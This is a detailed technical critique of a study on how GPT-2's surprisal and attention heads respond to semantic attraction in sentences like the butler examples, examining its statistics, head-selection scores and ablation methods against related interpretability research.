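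Some of the statistics Ryu prints can't be right. A t value is an estimate divided by its standard error. For GPT-2's dependents, Ryu gives an estimate of 4.81, a standard error of 0.84 and a t value of 4.86, but 4.81 divided by 0.84 is 5.73. The effect is large whichever figure is wrong. For the human distractor effect, Ryu gives an estimate of 0.04, a standard error of 0.13 and a t value of 2.85, but the first two figures would make t about 0.3. Cunnings and Sturt's table has an estimate of 0.036 and a standard error of 0.013, so Ryu's standard error is evidently ten times too large. These human figures also cover the verb and the three words after it, while the models' surprisals are for the verb alone.

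The 1.57 bits is probably the distractor's effect with one kind of dependent, not its average effect over both kinds. In all four models, the interaction's standard error is about 1.41 times each of the other two. That ratio, the square root of 2, arises when a regression measures the effect of each noun with the other noun fixed at one level.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Semantic Attraction?* (Cong, Chersoni and colleagues, \*SEM 2023) tested GPT-2, the smaller DistilGPT-2 and the larger GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 32 sets. "Semantic attraction" is another name for the effect that Cunnings and Sturt found. Cong and colleagues found a significant distractor effect in every model. Their analysis allowed for some sets having more predictable verbs than others. Ryu's simpler regression did not, which may be why the distractor effect was only borderline there.

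The next table breaks down how much an implausible distractor raised the verb's surprisal. Cong and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, so the table's values aren't directly comparable with Ryu's, which are in bits.

| Model | Implausible object | Plausible object | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.12 (p = .021) | 0.56 (p = .48) | p = .29 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 1.38 (p < .001) | 0.82 (p = .039) | p = .19 |
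| GPT-Neo | 1.32 (p = .013) | 0.36 (p = .84) | p = .11 |

In all three models, the distractor had a larger effect when the object was implausible, as it did for people, but the interaction was not significant in any model. Cong and colleagues conclude that a plausible distractor makes the verb less surprising whatever the object is. Ryu thinks a larger set of sentences might reveal an interaction. The estimates are consistent with either view, and the two studies aren't independent evidence because they use the same sentences.

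When Cong and colleagues averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, only DistilGPT-2 had a significant interaction (p = .038). They describe this as the most human-like result, but the plausible distractor lowered surprisal more in plausible sentences (by 0.05) than in implausible ones (by 0.01), which is the opposite of the human pattern. This average also includes the surprisal of the swapped nouns.

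Newer work on agreement has found the interaction missing here. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) used sentences about a slogan on a poster, with "was" or "were" as the verb. When the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural, a plural distractor lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits. The paper found no evidence of a distractor effect in grammatical sentences. Language models can therefore produce the human pattern, at least when the cue is number.

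### Prediction before the verb

The surprisal results don't show retrieval in Cunnings and Sturt's sense. In their theory, the verb supplies the "shatterable" cue, so retrieval can begin only once the reader has seen the verb. But GPT-2 computes the verb's surprisal before it receives the verb, so if "cup" lowers the surprisal of "shattered", the model has used that word to predict the verb.

The match with the human data is also looser than it seems. Total viewing time includes looks back at the verb after the reader has seen later words, and GPT-2's single pass has no equivalent to this. First-pass time is the closer comparison, and the distractor had no detectable effect on readers' first-pass times.

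General relatedness could explain the models' distractor effect. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. The models did worse when the impossible word was more closely related to its context, so relatedness can raise a word's probability even where the word makes no sense. Similarly, mentioning a man by a tree could make "chopped" more likely even if the model isn't confused about what he chopped.

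*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports a similar illusion in Dutch, in which a matching distractor lowered surprisal in incoherent passages. It links this to models' tendency to favour tokens already in the prompt. Simple repetition can't explain the butler sentences, because "shattered" appears only once.

### Attention as retrieval

Attention from the verb is a better place to look for retrieval, because the model computes the query after it has received the verb. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) describe the parallel between attention and retrieval, crediting earlier work by Ryu and Richard Lewis. The query corresponds to the cues, the keys to the features of the items in memory, and the attention weights to how strongly each item responds. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) adds that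 the values correspond to the retrieved content. The model learns all these features in training, so researchers don't have to specify features such as "shatterable" in advance.

Cue-based theories allow one or two retrievals per word, whereas the small GPT-2 uses 144 attention heads at every word. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head. The network reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. They tested it on sentences from a 2022 experiment by Anna Laurinavichyute and Titus von der Malsburg, in which people judged whether a verb could continue a phrase. "Cuts" is a poor continuation of "The drawer with the handle really", but people accepted it more often when "knife" replaced "handle".

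Their measure compares the attention weight from a verb $v$ to its subject $s$ with the weight from $v$ to the other noun $n$:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{\alpha_{vs}}{\alpha_{vs} + \alpha_{vn}}$$

The ratio fell when "knife" replaced "handle", as the theory predicts. It also fell when the other noun matched the verb in number. The number effect was larger than the semantic effect, although the two were about the same size in people. The model's surprisal matched the human pattern better than the ratio did. Timkey and Linzen suggest that semantic attraction may have more to do with violated expectations than with retrieval.

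They also examined four GPT-2 heads that Ryu and Lewis had picked out for tracking grammatical links. Head 4_3 gave relatively less attention to the subject when the other noun matched the verb in number, but did not respond to a noun that suited the verb's meaning. Head 3_6 did the reverse.

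## Scoring GPT-2's heads on dependents and on distractors

Timkey and Linzen examined four GPT-2 heads, but Ryu scored all 144 on Cunnings and Sturt's sentences to find heads that attend more to a noun that suits the verb, even when that noun is not grammatically linked to the verb. Ryu gave each head two scores, one for the dependents ("plate" and "letter") and one for the distractors ("cup" and "tie").

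### The accuracy score

Ryu compared the attention weight from the verb to a noun in two versions of a sentence that differ only in that noun. A head gets a point if the plausible noun receives more attention, and its accuracy is the share of sentence sets in which it gets the point:

$$\text{Accuracy}_{lh} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\text{Attn}(pl_j, v_j) > \text{Attn}(impl_j, v_j)\right]$$

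Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head and $k$ is the number of sentence sets. In set $j$, $v_j$ is the verb, and $pl_j$ and $impl_j$ are the plausible and implausible nouns. The square brackets equal 1 if the inequality inside them is true and 0 otherwise. A head with no preference should score about 50%.

Each set allows four comparisons, two for each type of noun:

| Noun type | First version | Second version | Head gets a point if |
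|---|---|---|---|
| dependents | plate, cup | letter, cup | "plate" gets more than "letter" |
| dependents | plate, tie | letter, tie | "plate" gets more than "letter" |
| distractors | plate, cup | plate, tie | "cup" gets more than "tie" |
| distractors | letter, cup | letter, tie | "cup" gets more than "tie" |

Ryu doesn't explain how the two results for a noun type combine into one accuracy, but an average seems the natural reading.

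This score avoids the main weakness of parse-matching. The two nouns occupy the same position in otherwise identical sentences, so a head that always attends to the previous word, or to the word five places back, should attend equally to "plate" and "letter". Ryu's rule of dropping sets with multi-token words also helps, because if "daffodil" took up more tokens than "pavement", the verb's position would differ between the two versions and attention to the noun would be split across several tokens.

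Accuracy measures how often a head gives the plausible noun more attention, but not how much more. A head might give almost all its attention to the first token of the text, 0.004 to "plate" and 0.003 to "letter", and it would still get the point. Ryu also computed the attention difference, which adds up the gaps in weight over all the sets. The two measures can rank heads in opposite orders. A head that gave the plausible noun 0.001 more in each of 32 sets would have an accuracy of 100% and a total difference of 0.032. A head that gave it 0.5 more in half the sets and 0.01 less in the other half would have an accuracy of 50% and a total difference of 7.84. Ryu's appendix maps both measures for every head, but Ryu selected heads by accuracy alone.

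### Eighteen heads, or nineteen

To count as a plausibility head, a head had to score above 70% on the dependents and above 70% on the distractors. Ryu chose the cutoff "at my discretion". The paper reports eighteen such heads, an eighth of the model, but it lists nineteen:

| Layer | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5, 10 |
| 1 | 5, 6, 11 |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 10 |
| 5 | 10, 11 |
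| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 1, 9 |
| 8 | 3, 10 |
| 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 11 | none |

The preprint of Ryu's paper has the same mismatch. Both versions again give the number as eighteen when they disable the heads and compare them with random sets of the same size. The list therefore probably contains one head too many, but the text doesn't show which one. The two most accurate heads are (1, 6) and (5, 10), at 95%.

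Ryu describes the plausibility heads as spread relatively evenly over the model, unlike the heads for word position or a single grammatical relation that Elena Voita and colleagues found in a smaller region in 2019. The listed heads occupy ten of the twelve layers, although six of the heads are in the bottom two layers. The comparison of head counts is weaker, because the number of plausibility heads depends on Ryu's cutoff.

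The three heads in layer 0 work on vectors that carry only each word and its position, so they cannot detect that "plate" is the object of "shattered". The compared nouns share a position, so a preference for "plate" over "letter" must come from the words. Heads in later layers could also be using grammar.

Ryu's list includes head (4, 3) and leaves out (3, 6), but in Timkey and Linzen's test, head 3_6 responded to meaning and head 4_3 did not. If both papers number the heads in the same way, the results seem to conflict for both heads. Both results may still be right, because Timkey and Linzen measured the subject's share of attention relative to another noun, whereas Ryu compared two candidate objects, or two candidate distractors, in the same position.

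### What a pass on each noun type means

Ryu's appendix divides the heads into those that pass on both noun types, those that pass on only one, and those that pass on neither. (Its labels call the dependents "subjects", although the plate is the object of "shattered".)

A head that passes on both attends more to plausible nouns whether or not they have a grammatical link to the verb. A head that passes only on dependents may combine grammar and meaning. These heads matter most for separating grammar from meaning, but Ryu marks them on a map without discussing them. Why a head would pass only on distractors is less clear. The distractor is closer to the verb than the object is, so such a head might respond to the verb's meaning but attend only to nearby nouns.

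Many of the heads that pass on neither dependents nor distractors presumably have nothing to do with verbs and nouns. But a head that followed only grammar would also fail on both, because it would have no consistent preference between "plate" and "letter" and would score about 50%.

Ryu's method finds role-independent heads, meaning heads that still prefer a plausible noun when that noun is not the verb's object. Ryu did not design it to find grammatical heads, and it cannot find them because none of the four comparisons is between an object and a distractor.

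Ryu writes that the heads' ability to detect plausibility seems independent of their ability to process syntactic dependencies. Even that claim needs more evidence than two passing scores, as three hypothetical heads show. With 32 sets, a head must get at least 23 right to exceed 70%.

| Invented head | Dependents | Distractors | Result under the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 of 32 (72%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | passes on dependents only |
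| B | 31 of 32 (97%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | passes on both |
| C | 22 of 32 (69%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | passes on neither |

Head A looks sensitive to grammar because of a single sentence set, and another single set separates it from head C. Head B counts as working regardless of grammar, but it does much better on dependents. That gap is unlikely to be luck, because at worst head B does better on the dependents in nine sets and on the distractors in one, and ten fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

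The 70% rule asks whether each score is high, and never asks whether the two scores differ. To test for a difference, a researcher would subtract one plausibility effect from the other within each set:

$$D_j = \left[\alpha_{\text{plate}} - \alpha_{\text{letter}}\right] - \left[\alpha_{\text{cup}} - \alpha_{\text{tie}}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the verb to each noun. If the average of $D_j$ is clearly above zero, plausibility matters more for the verb's object than for the distractor. If a head is role-independent, the average should be close to zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any sizable difference. A non-significant result wouldn't be enough, since a small, noisy set of sentences can easily produce one. Even a clear difference would need to be interpreted carefully, because the object and the distractor are at different distances from the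 verb.

### Could chance produce eighteen heads?

Ryu scored 144 heads, so some might have passed by luck. Random guessing would get 23 or more of 32 answers right about 1% of the time. If all 144 heads were at chance, one or two would pass on dependents and one or two on distractors. But a given head would pass on both only about once in 10,000 tries, so the expected number of double passes is about 0.014. Eighteen heads passed on both, which chance alone does not explain.

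Ryu's dropped sets hardly change this conclusion. The paper does not report how many sets remained. If 20 remained, a head would need 15 correct, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time, and the expected number of double passes would still be 0.06. Rare words such as "crumpet" and "candlestick" are the most likely to have taken more than one token.

The 95% scores are a small clue to how many sets Ryu used. With 32 sets, 30 correct is 94% and 31 correct is 97%, so no score out of 32 rounds to 95%. One miss in 19 to 22 sets would give 95%, as would three misses in 64 comparisons, if Ryu used all 32 sets and pooled the two comparisons for each noun type.

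Pooling the two comparisons would not double the evidence, because they are nearly identical. In layer 0 they are exactly the same, since the score for "plate" doesn't depend on whether the butler has a cup or a tie. A head that scores "plate" above "letter" in one case must therefore do so in the other.

Luck matters more for heads near the cutoff. If a head would attend more to the plausible noun in 75% of all such sentences, for both noun types, then with 32 sets it would pass each test about 74% of the time and both tests only about 54% of the time. A head with a true rate of 65% would pass a single test about 27% of the time. Scoring the heads on new sentences, which Ryu did not do, would therefore probably produce a somewhat different list, even if GPT-2 has a real group of plausibility heads.

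### Heads that prefer certain nouns

A head that ignores the verb and attends more to some nouns than to others is a stronger baseline than random guessing. Such a head might attend more to "plate" than to "letter" whether the verb was "shattered", "posted" or "forgot". Ryu's accuracy score cannot detect this because the verb never changes within a set.

The formula for attention shows how it could happen. A verb's query can be split into the average query of all verbs, $\bar{q}$, and the part specific to that verb, $u_v$. The difference between the scores of the two nouns is then

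$$s_{\text{plate}} - s_{\text{letter}} = \frac{\bar{q} \cdot (k_{\text{plate}} - k_{\text{letter}}) + u_v \cdot (k_{\text{plate}} - k_{\text{letter}})}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first term is the same for every verb. Only the second has anything to do with shattering. A head could have a second term of zero and still pass, provided the first term happened to favor the plausible nouns. (The split is exact only in layer 0. Higher up, the verb's query also contains information from the rest of the sentence, which differs between versions.)

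A head that ignores the verb and ranks nouns in a fixed order could score at most 30 of 32 on dependents. It must get one set wrong whenever two sets use the same nouns with their roles reversed, and the 32 sets in Cunnings and Sturt's appendix include only two such pairs among the dependents. A tent is the plausible object of "moved" and a tree the implausible one, while the reverse is true for "planted". A glass is a more plausible object of "cracked" than a shirt is, while the reverse is true for "wore".

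No pair of distractors appears again with the plausible and implausible nouns swapped. Some distractors appear in several sets. For example, "house" is the plausible one when paired with "tree" but the implausible one when paired with "gun". These orderings never form a cycle, so a fixed ranking of the distractors could score 32 of 32. A single ranking of all the nouns could achieve both scores.

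These values, 30 and 32, are upper bounds. A head that ranked nouns at random would do no better than chance. To come near 30 and 32, a head's ranking would have to match plausibility in almost every set, which would require the plausible nouns to share some property besides suiting their verbs.

By a rough count, the implausible noun is a place or a fixed structure, such as a pond, fence or building, and the plausible noun is neither, in 9 of the 32 dependent pairs and 11 of the 32 distractor pairs. The reverse happens about once among the dependent pairs and once among the distractor pairs, as when "garage" is the plausible object of "built" and "flower" the implausible one. A head that attended less to places and structures, whatever the verb, and chose at random on the other pairs would average about 20 of 32 on dependents and 21 of 32 on distractors. It would pass both tests about 4%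 of the time, several hundred times as often as a head that chose at random on every pair.

That preference alone can't explain Ryu's result either. If all 144 heads had it, about five would pass. But a head with several such preferences could do better, and Ryu reports nothing that rules this out.

The 95% scores are slight evidence against this explanation for the best two heads, (1, 6) and (5, 10). If that figure holds for their dependents, and the token rule excluded neither reversed pair, both heads did better than any fixed ranking could. But they beat the bound by about one set, and the words before a noun can change its key slightly between sentences, so a head whose attention depends little on the verb might score as well. Ryu reports only that the other heads scored above 70%, which doesn't provide even this evidence.

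A true plausibility head would also be harder to implement than a head for number agreement, because different verbs depend on different semantic cues. To pass properly, it would have to connect "sailed" with yachts, "knitted" with jumpers and "peeled" with oranges, using the same three matrices. A head could realistically do this by attending to nouns whose vectors resemble the verb's in some respect. But a general preference for certain nouns is simpler, and a good test should be able to rule it out.

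### Pairing the same nouns with other verbs

The way to expose a verb-blind head is to use each noun with one verb it suits and one it doesn't. Cunnings and Sturt's materials already contain the words for this. "Yacht" is a plausible object of "sailed", and in another set "steak" is a plausible object of "grilled". Both nouns could appear with both verbs, as in "Wendy remembered the yacht that the man quite confidently grilled". Two invented heads would give weights like these:

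| Invented head | sailed: yacht | sailed: steak | grilled: yacht | grilled: steak | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb-blind | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 of 2 |
| sensitive to the verb | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 of 2 |

If every noun pair appeared in both directions, a head that ignored the verb would score exactly 50%, no matter which nouns it favored. In the formula above, subtracting the result for "grilled" from the result for "sailed" cancels the term that all verbs share.

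GPT-2 suits this control well because its attention is one-way. The key for "yacht" is the same whether "sailed" or "grilled" follows, so any change in the score must come from the verb's query.

The distractors could swap verbs in the same way, with "the man with the boat" and "the man with the pork". This would require writing contexts that suit both verbs and collecting new plausibility ratings, which is a modest amount of work. The design would still not show whether a head responds to plausibility or to general relatedness, since yachts are both plausible things to sail and strongly associated with sailing.

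The two reversed pairs in the original materials allow an easier first check. Across those four sets, a head that ignores the verb entirely would get two right, while a head that matches nouns to verbs would get all four. Four sets are too few to classify any one head, because random guessing gets all four right one time in sixteen. But if the selected heads averaged close to four, a fixed preference for certain nouns would be a poor explanation for the group's scores. Ryu reports no scores for individual sets.

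### Attempts since 2023

Zeng and Doumas (2024), in *Illusion of Plausibility with Large Language Models*, come closest to a second attempt. Their short conference abstract describes testing models on sentences from earlier psycholinguistic studies by measuring surprisal, asking for plausibility judgments, and identifying relevant attention heads to see where they attended.

The first two methods worked. Plausibility affected both surprisal and the models' ratings, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 each showed something like the human illusion. GPT-3 was closer to people, because the distractor affected its surprisal only in implausible sentences. Ryu and Cong and colleagues had found no significant interaction of this kind at the verb in smaller models.

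Zeng and Doumas describe their attention results as "promising but non-significant". OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, so these results presumably came from GPT-2. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not name the heads or explain how Zeng and Doumas chose them. The results are therefore hard to count as a failed replication of Ryu, since a different choice of heads or a stricter statistical test could explain the difference. But they don't confirm Ryu's finding either, and the evidence for Ryu's heads still comes from one set of sentences and one model.

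Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring on a newer model, though recent studies measure related things. *When Context Misleads*, the study of Dutch models, measures attention entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its attention but not which noun receives it. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) is closer to Ryu's setup because it measures attention from a verb to its grammatical partner and to a distractor. But it concerns agreement, where a noun competes because of its form rather than its meaning. It also takes attention from BERT-style models and surprisal from GPT-2-style models, so the two measures describe different networks.

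*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) chose heads in nearly the opposite way to Ryu. The study examined why models are poor at judging whether a verb is plausible when its subject and object trade places. In GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, it selected the head with the most attention from the verb to the subject, then measured that head's attention to both nouns. This method selects for a grammatical role before considering plausibility, but it is biased because a head chosen for its large weight on the subject will tend to favor the subject in the sentences used to choose it, even if its attention depends on word order or the meaning of particular nouns.

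## Removing the selected heads from GPT-2

A head that attends more to "plate" than to "letter" may have no influence on what GPT-2 predicts. The attention weight only sets how much of a word's value vector goes into the head's output. If that vector is small, or if no later layer uses what the head adds, the weight has little or no effect. Other heads may supply the same information, so removing this one could leave the predictions unchanged.

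A head can even lower the probability of the word it attends to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head (10, 7), which is on Ryu's list, attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", the head attends to "love" and lowers the probability of a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

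The same mechanism may explain how (10, 7) passed the plausibility test. After "shattered", GPT-2 may assign some probability to a breakable noun as the next word, and the head would then attend to any such noun already in the sentence. It would attend more to "plate" than to "letter", and more to "cup" than to "tie", while making the nouns it attends to less likely as the next word. Because "shattered" doesn't appear earlier in the sentence, the mechanism can't act on the verb directly.

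To find out whether the selected heads matter, Ryu removed them and measured the verb's surprisal again. Any change must come from what the removed heads did at earlier words, such as "cup" and "accidentally", because attention from "shattered" comes too late to affect that word's own surprisal. The removal therefore does not quite test the attention that Ryu had scored.

### The plausibility effects after removal

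Ryu removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero. As a control, Ryu removed 100 random sets of eighteen heads and averaged the surprisals. The table gives the increase in the verb's surprisal, in bits, when a noun is implausible, with standard errors in brackets.

| Heads removed | Dependents | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.81 (0.84), p < .001 | 1.57 (0.84), p = .06 |
| eighteen random heads | 2.40 (0.69), p < .001 | 1.70 (0.69), p < .05 |
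| the selected heads | 0.77 (0.53), p = .15 | 0.71 (0.54), p = .19 |
| only (0, 10) | 1.29 (0.61), p < .05 | 1.40 (0.61), p < .05 |

Removing the selected heads cut the effect of the dependents by 84% and that of the distractors by 55%. Removing random sets of heads halved the effect of the dependents and left that of the distractors about the same. The selected heads therefore seem to matter more than random ones, although removing even a random eighth of its heads makes GPT-2 much less sensitive to the verb's object.

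Ryu reports that removing the selected heads eliminated the plausibility effects. But a non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with an effect of zero, and they may also be compatible with sizable effects. The standard errors give 95% intervals of about -0.3 to 1.8 bits for both kinds of noun. The interval for distractors includes the intact model's effect of 1.57 bits, so these figures don't even establish that the distractor effect shrank. The estimates aren't negligible either. A difference of 0.77 bits makes the verb 1.7 times as probable after a plausible object, compared with 28 times in the intact model.

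The random sets show the same problem in reverse. The distractor effect became significant because the standard error was smaller, although the estimate hardly changed.

It is more useful to test whether removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones. The two results differ by 1.63 bits for dependents and 0.99 for distractors. If the results were independent, each difference would have a standard error of almost 0.9 bits, and neither would be significant. But they come from the same sentences, so a paired test would probably be more sensitive. One could also count how many random sets do as much damage as the selected set. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) did this with 1,000 random sets. Ryu averaged the results from the 100 random sets, so we can't tell whether the selected set did more damage than all of them or only most.

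General damage could also shrink a plausibility effect by flattening the model's predictions. A model that gave every word the same probability would have no plausibility effect. The standard errors fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, which suggests some flattening, because they depend on how much the verbs' surprisals vary for reasons other than plausibility. If the plausibility effects had shrunk in the same proportion, they would have been about 3.0 bits for dependents and 1.0 for distractors, but they fell to 0.77 and 0.71. This rough calculation suggests that flattening explains only part of the loss for dependents and perhaps most of it for distractors.

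### One head at a time

Ryu then removed the selected heads one by one, starting with the most accurate, and measured both effects after each removal. The effect of the distractors declined gradually, but the effect of the dependents dropped suddenly when Ryu removed head (0, 10). The same sudden drop occurred when Ryu removed the heads in random orders.

Removing head (0, 10) alone reduced the dependent effect from 4.81 bits to 1.29, a loss of 3.52 bits, compared with 4.04 when all the selected heads were removed. For distractors, it accounts for only 0.17 of the 0.86 bits lost.

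This weakens the comparison with random heads, because the selected set always contains (0, 10), whereas a random set of eighteen from the 144 heads would include it one time in eight. Removing that head alone also reduced the dependent effect more than removing eighteen random heads did, so the selected set's advantage on dependents could come almost entirely from (0, 10). A fairer control would have removed (0, 10) together with seventeen random heads. The other selected heads seem to matter more for distractors, but the statistical evidence is weakest there.

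### Why (0, 10) is a poor candidate

Removing head (0, 10) raised the verb's surprisal by an average of 2.79 bits across the four versions of the sentence, making the verb about one-seventh as probable whether or not the nouns suit it. Removing eighteen random heads raised it by only 1.89 bits.

Ryu checked whether this happens in ordinary text by removing each of the 144 heads in turn and running GPT-2 on "The Money Box", a 41-sentence story by Hans Christian Andersen. The paper reports the average surprisal per token and calls it perplexity, which is normally 2 raised to that power. Average surprisal was 5.47 bits for the intact model and 7.27 bits without (0, 10), equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 44 to 154. For 95% of the heads, removal changed average surprisal by less than 0.1 bits. Ryu concludes that (0, 10) helps GPT-2 predict words in general and does not specialize in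 plausibility.

The head's position in the model supports the same conclusion. Head (0, 10) is in layer 0, so it can't distinguish the verb's object from a distractor, but removing it weakened the dependent effect far more than the distractor effect. That difference must arise in later layers, which can represent sentence structure but evidently work badly without this head's output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that, on web text, this head attends strongly to the current token. Its output at "plate" is therefore largely a transformed copy of "plate". Later layers may rely on that copy to represent each word. If so, removing the head would degrade the model's representation of every word in a sentence.

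Huang also found that head (0, 10) was among the five most important heads in GPT-2 for a copying task unrelated to plausibility. The prompt contains four random words followed by the first three again, and the model has to produce the fourth. Removing one of these five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by an average of about 0.6 bits. Huang found only weak evidence that the heads mattered more for copying than for addition problems (p = .078, and p = .274 in a larger rerun).

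### Other roles of the same heads

GPT-2 small is one of the most closely studied language models, and other researchers had already described several heads on Ryu's list. Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the remaining name into the prediction. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), Lan, Torr and Barez studied how GPT-2 continues series of numbers and months. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) describes an inspection of all 144 heads using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into more readable features.

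| Head on Ryu's list | Role in other work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (3, 0) | duplicate-token heads: attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence | Wang and colleagues |
| (0, 10) | "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, with attention spread over other words too | Wang and colleagues |
| (0, 5) | duplicate-token head, judging by nine of its top ten features | *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* |
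| (1, 5) | attends from numbers to numbers and from months to months | Lan and colleagues |
| (4, 4) | does the same, but only when the series is in order | Lan and colleagues |
| (7, 9), (8, 10) | reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name | Wang and colleagues |
| (10, 7) | lowers the probability of the name it attends to | Wang and colleagues |

Six of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit are among the 19 on Ryu's list. Nineteen heads picked at random would include three or four from the circuit on average, and six or more about 10% of the time, so the overall overlap is unremarkable. But the list includes all three of the circuit's duplicate-token heads, which would happen by chance only about one time in 500. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this class has the most striking overlap of the circuit's seven.

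These heads may be responding to similarity. A head that finds earlier copies of a word by comparing vectors will probably also give some attention to words that resemble it. "Shattered" has no earlier copy in the butler sentence, so the head may attend to whichever noun has the most similar vector. "Plate" could get more attention than "letter" simply because it occurs in contexts more like those of "shattered". The heads that connect months with months would also fit this explanation.

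If it is right, the heads detect semantic relatedness, not plausibility, and they should prefer "shards" to "plate" as the object of "shattered".

The overlap does not rule out a role in plausibility, since a head can do several things. Of all 144 heads, only 14 had ten top features that were all closely related, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions. Head (7, 9), for example, helps suppress the repeated name in the indirect-object task, but its features were mostly for phrases that give reasons, such as "just because". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* calls the method a rough heuristic, and ten features per head is a small sample. Still, "plausibility head" is best understood as describing how a head behaves on Ryu's sentences rather than its overall function.

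### Setting a head to zero

An intact head always passes on some mixture of values, so setting all its attention weights to zero may give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output. They found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, the model Ryu used.

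They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting the output of head $h$ on text $x$ into two parts:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average output and $\delta_h(x)$ is the part specific to the text. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. If later layers depend heavily on the average output of head (0, 10), much of the damage from zeroing the head could come from losing that constant rather than information about plates or letters.

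The choice of reference texts also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. For the butler sentences, averaging a head's output over the four versions of a sentence would similarly preserve the sentence's structure and most of its words, and remove only what distinguishes "plate" from "letter" and "cup" from "tie". If the plausibility effects still collapsed, general damage to the model would be a much less likely explanation.

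*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) covers other options, including resampling, which replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen text. Researchers studying newer models have used activation patching.

Zeroing isn't always misleading. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with mean ablation on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The score dropped by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation. But similar results in a much larger model are only limited evidence that zeroing (0, 10) is reliable, given how much GPT-2's general performance depends on that head.

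A coding error can also remove the wrong parts of the model. GPT-2 combines the outputs of a layer's heads with a shared matrix, and Huang found a program that zeroed part of the combined output, which removed a little of every head. The faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated estimates of each head's importance (r = 0.057) and shared none of their top five heads. Ryu's method, as the paper describes it, avoids this mistake because it sets attention weights to zero before the heads are combined.

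Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the correct name, GPT-2's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to heads like (10, 7), which have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone.

A head's importance therefore depends on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama 3 models and repeated the fitting ten times. Across their tasks, 84% of heads helped or hurt performance in at least one run, but on the grammar task, fewer than 2% helped in every run. The gradual decline that Ryu found for distractors likewise doesn't show how much each head contributes, since the size of each drop may depend on which heads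 had already been removed.

### Random heads and matched heads

Ryu's random sets control for the number of heads removed, but not for their layers. Six of the nineteen listed heads are in the bottom two layers, where a random selection would have about three. Removing early heads may do more damage because all later layers depend on them, and four of the five heads that mattered most in Huang's copying task were in those two layers. Huang therefore also drew control heads from the same layers as the selected ones. On average, removing these did somewhat more damage than removing heads from anywhere in the model (0.051 compared with 0.029 nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits).

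Even a larger effect than either control's would not show that the heads are specific to plausibility. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the most important components for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components hurt performance much more than removing a random set with the same number of each type. But removing the components chosen for a different task hurt performance nearly as much. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. Many of these components were feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than single heads, so the numbers don't apply to Ryu's experiment, but removing heads chosen for a different task would still be a useful test there. Ryu measured general prediction after removing single heads but doesn't report it for the whole selected set.

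Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used closer controls in a study of ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They studied Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved throughout training. They measured how well the distance between a model's two vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. Then they looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to the modifier grew as the predictions improved.

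Two heads in layer 3 of the smallest model, Pythia-14M, stood out. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", head (3, 2) mostly attended to "of", so it had largely been attending based on position. Head (3, 1) still attended to "friendly".

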